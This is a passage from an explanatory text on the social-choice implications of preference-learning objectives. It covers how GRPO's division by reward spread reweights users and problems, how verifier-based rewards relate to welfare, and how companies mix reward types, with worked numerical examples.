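Brodkey and colleagues avoid ranking groups against each other by comparing each group's result with the best single policy for that group. Their method gives a guarantee for every group the designers list in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. On average, the worst-served group could have gained about 8% from a policy chosen for it alone (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 28% under Nash learning (1.28). Coffee is an easy case because serving one person a different coffee takes nothing from anyone else.

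### Dividing rewards by their spread

A technical step in some training algorithms can change the weights again. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward for the prompt) / (standard deviation for the prompt)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the objective, but dividing by the standard deviation does. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that with two answers per prompt, the better one always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. With very large groups, the objective for each prompt becomes its expected reward divided by the standard deviation. Without the division, the reward part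 of the objective is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

In the example of Ann's nine prompts and Bob's one, the model might produce one answer in Style A and one in Style B for each prompt. On Ann's prompts, the rewards are 0.6 for Style A and 0.5 for Style B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On Bob's, they are 0.1 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.4. On all ten prompts, the answer with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1.

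| | Pull towards Style A | Pull towards Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine prompts from Ann, one from Bob, no division | 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Nine prompts from Ann, one from Bob, with division | 9 | 1 |
| One prompt from each, no division | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| One prompt from each, with division | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the spread turns a close result into a large win for Style A. If the company gave Ann and Bob equal weight, Ann's slight preference would cancel out Bob's strong one. This method has the same flaw as scoring each person's best plan as 1 and worst as 0, because it ignores how much is at stake. It is more defensible if the rewards for different prompts aren't on a common scale, since a gap of 0.8 on Bob's prompt might then mean no more than a gap of 0.1 on Ann's. But a utilitarian needs a common scale, and dividing by the spread doesn't provide one.

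The practical effect seems to vary. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that the choice of normalization made little difference in short, 80-step runs with a small model. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) used a reward with a bonus for diverse answers. In that setting, the division shifted the predicted balance between answers by up to 0.19, and larger trained models came within 0.01 of the predictions.

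### Tasks with checkable answers

Much of the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models uses an automatic checker instead of raters. The checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct, or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The average reward over prompts is then the model's success rate.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) argues that even accuracy can be interpreted as a social welfare function. Any unweighted average implies a position on how to distribute benefits, and maximizing accuracy amounts to assuming that every user gains equally from a correct prediction and counts equally. This is a useful way to think about medical diagnoses, where each prediction concerns a patient, but it doesn't fit a set of competition problems, where no one needs the answers. The rewards would be the same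 even if solving the problems helped no one, so the objective adds up successes without being welfarist.

Training may not treat all successes alike. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that if the model solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). With large groups of answers, dividing by this standard deviation makes training maximize the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. Raising the success rate on a problem from 5% to 10% then adds 0.19 to the objective, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10.

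An improvement from 90% to 95% also adds 0.19, so the division favours problems at both extremes, not only those on which the model does worst. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on a set of 215,608 maths problems, those with success rates below 10% or above 90% supply 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulation with eight answers per problem, the share rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because the answers to an extreme problem are often all right or all wrong and so teach the model nothing. One variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division and goes back to maximizing the plain success rate.

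Companies can also combine the two kinds of reward. Lambert describes how the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used both checkable problems and reward models based on preferences. Suppose a company averages the two together, and maths problems make up 80% of the prompts. A change that raises the success rate on maths problems by 0.02 and lowers the average preference score by 0.05 would count as an improvement, because 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 is more than 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If maths problems made up half of the prompts, the same change would count as a loss.
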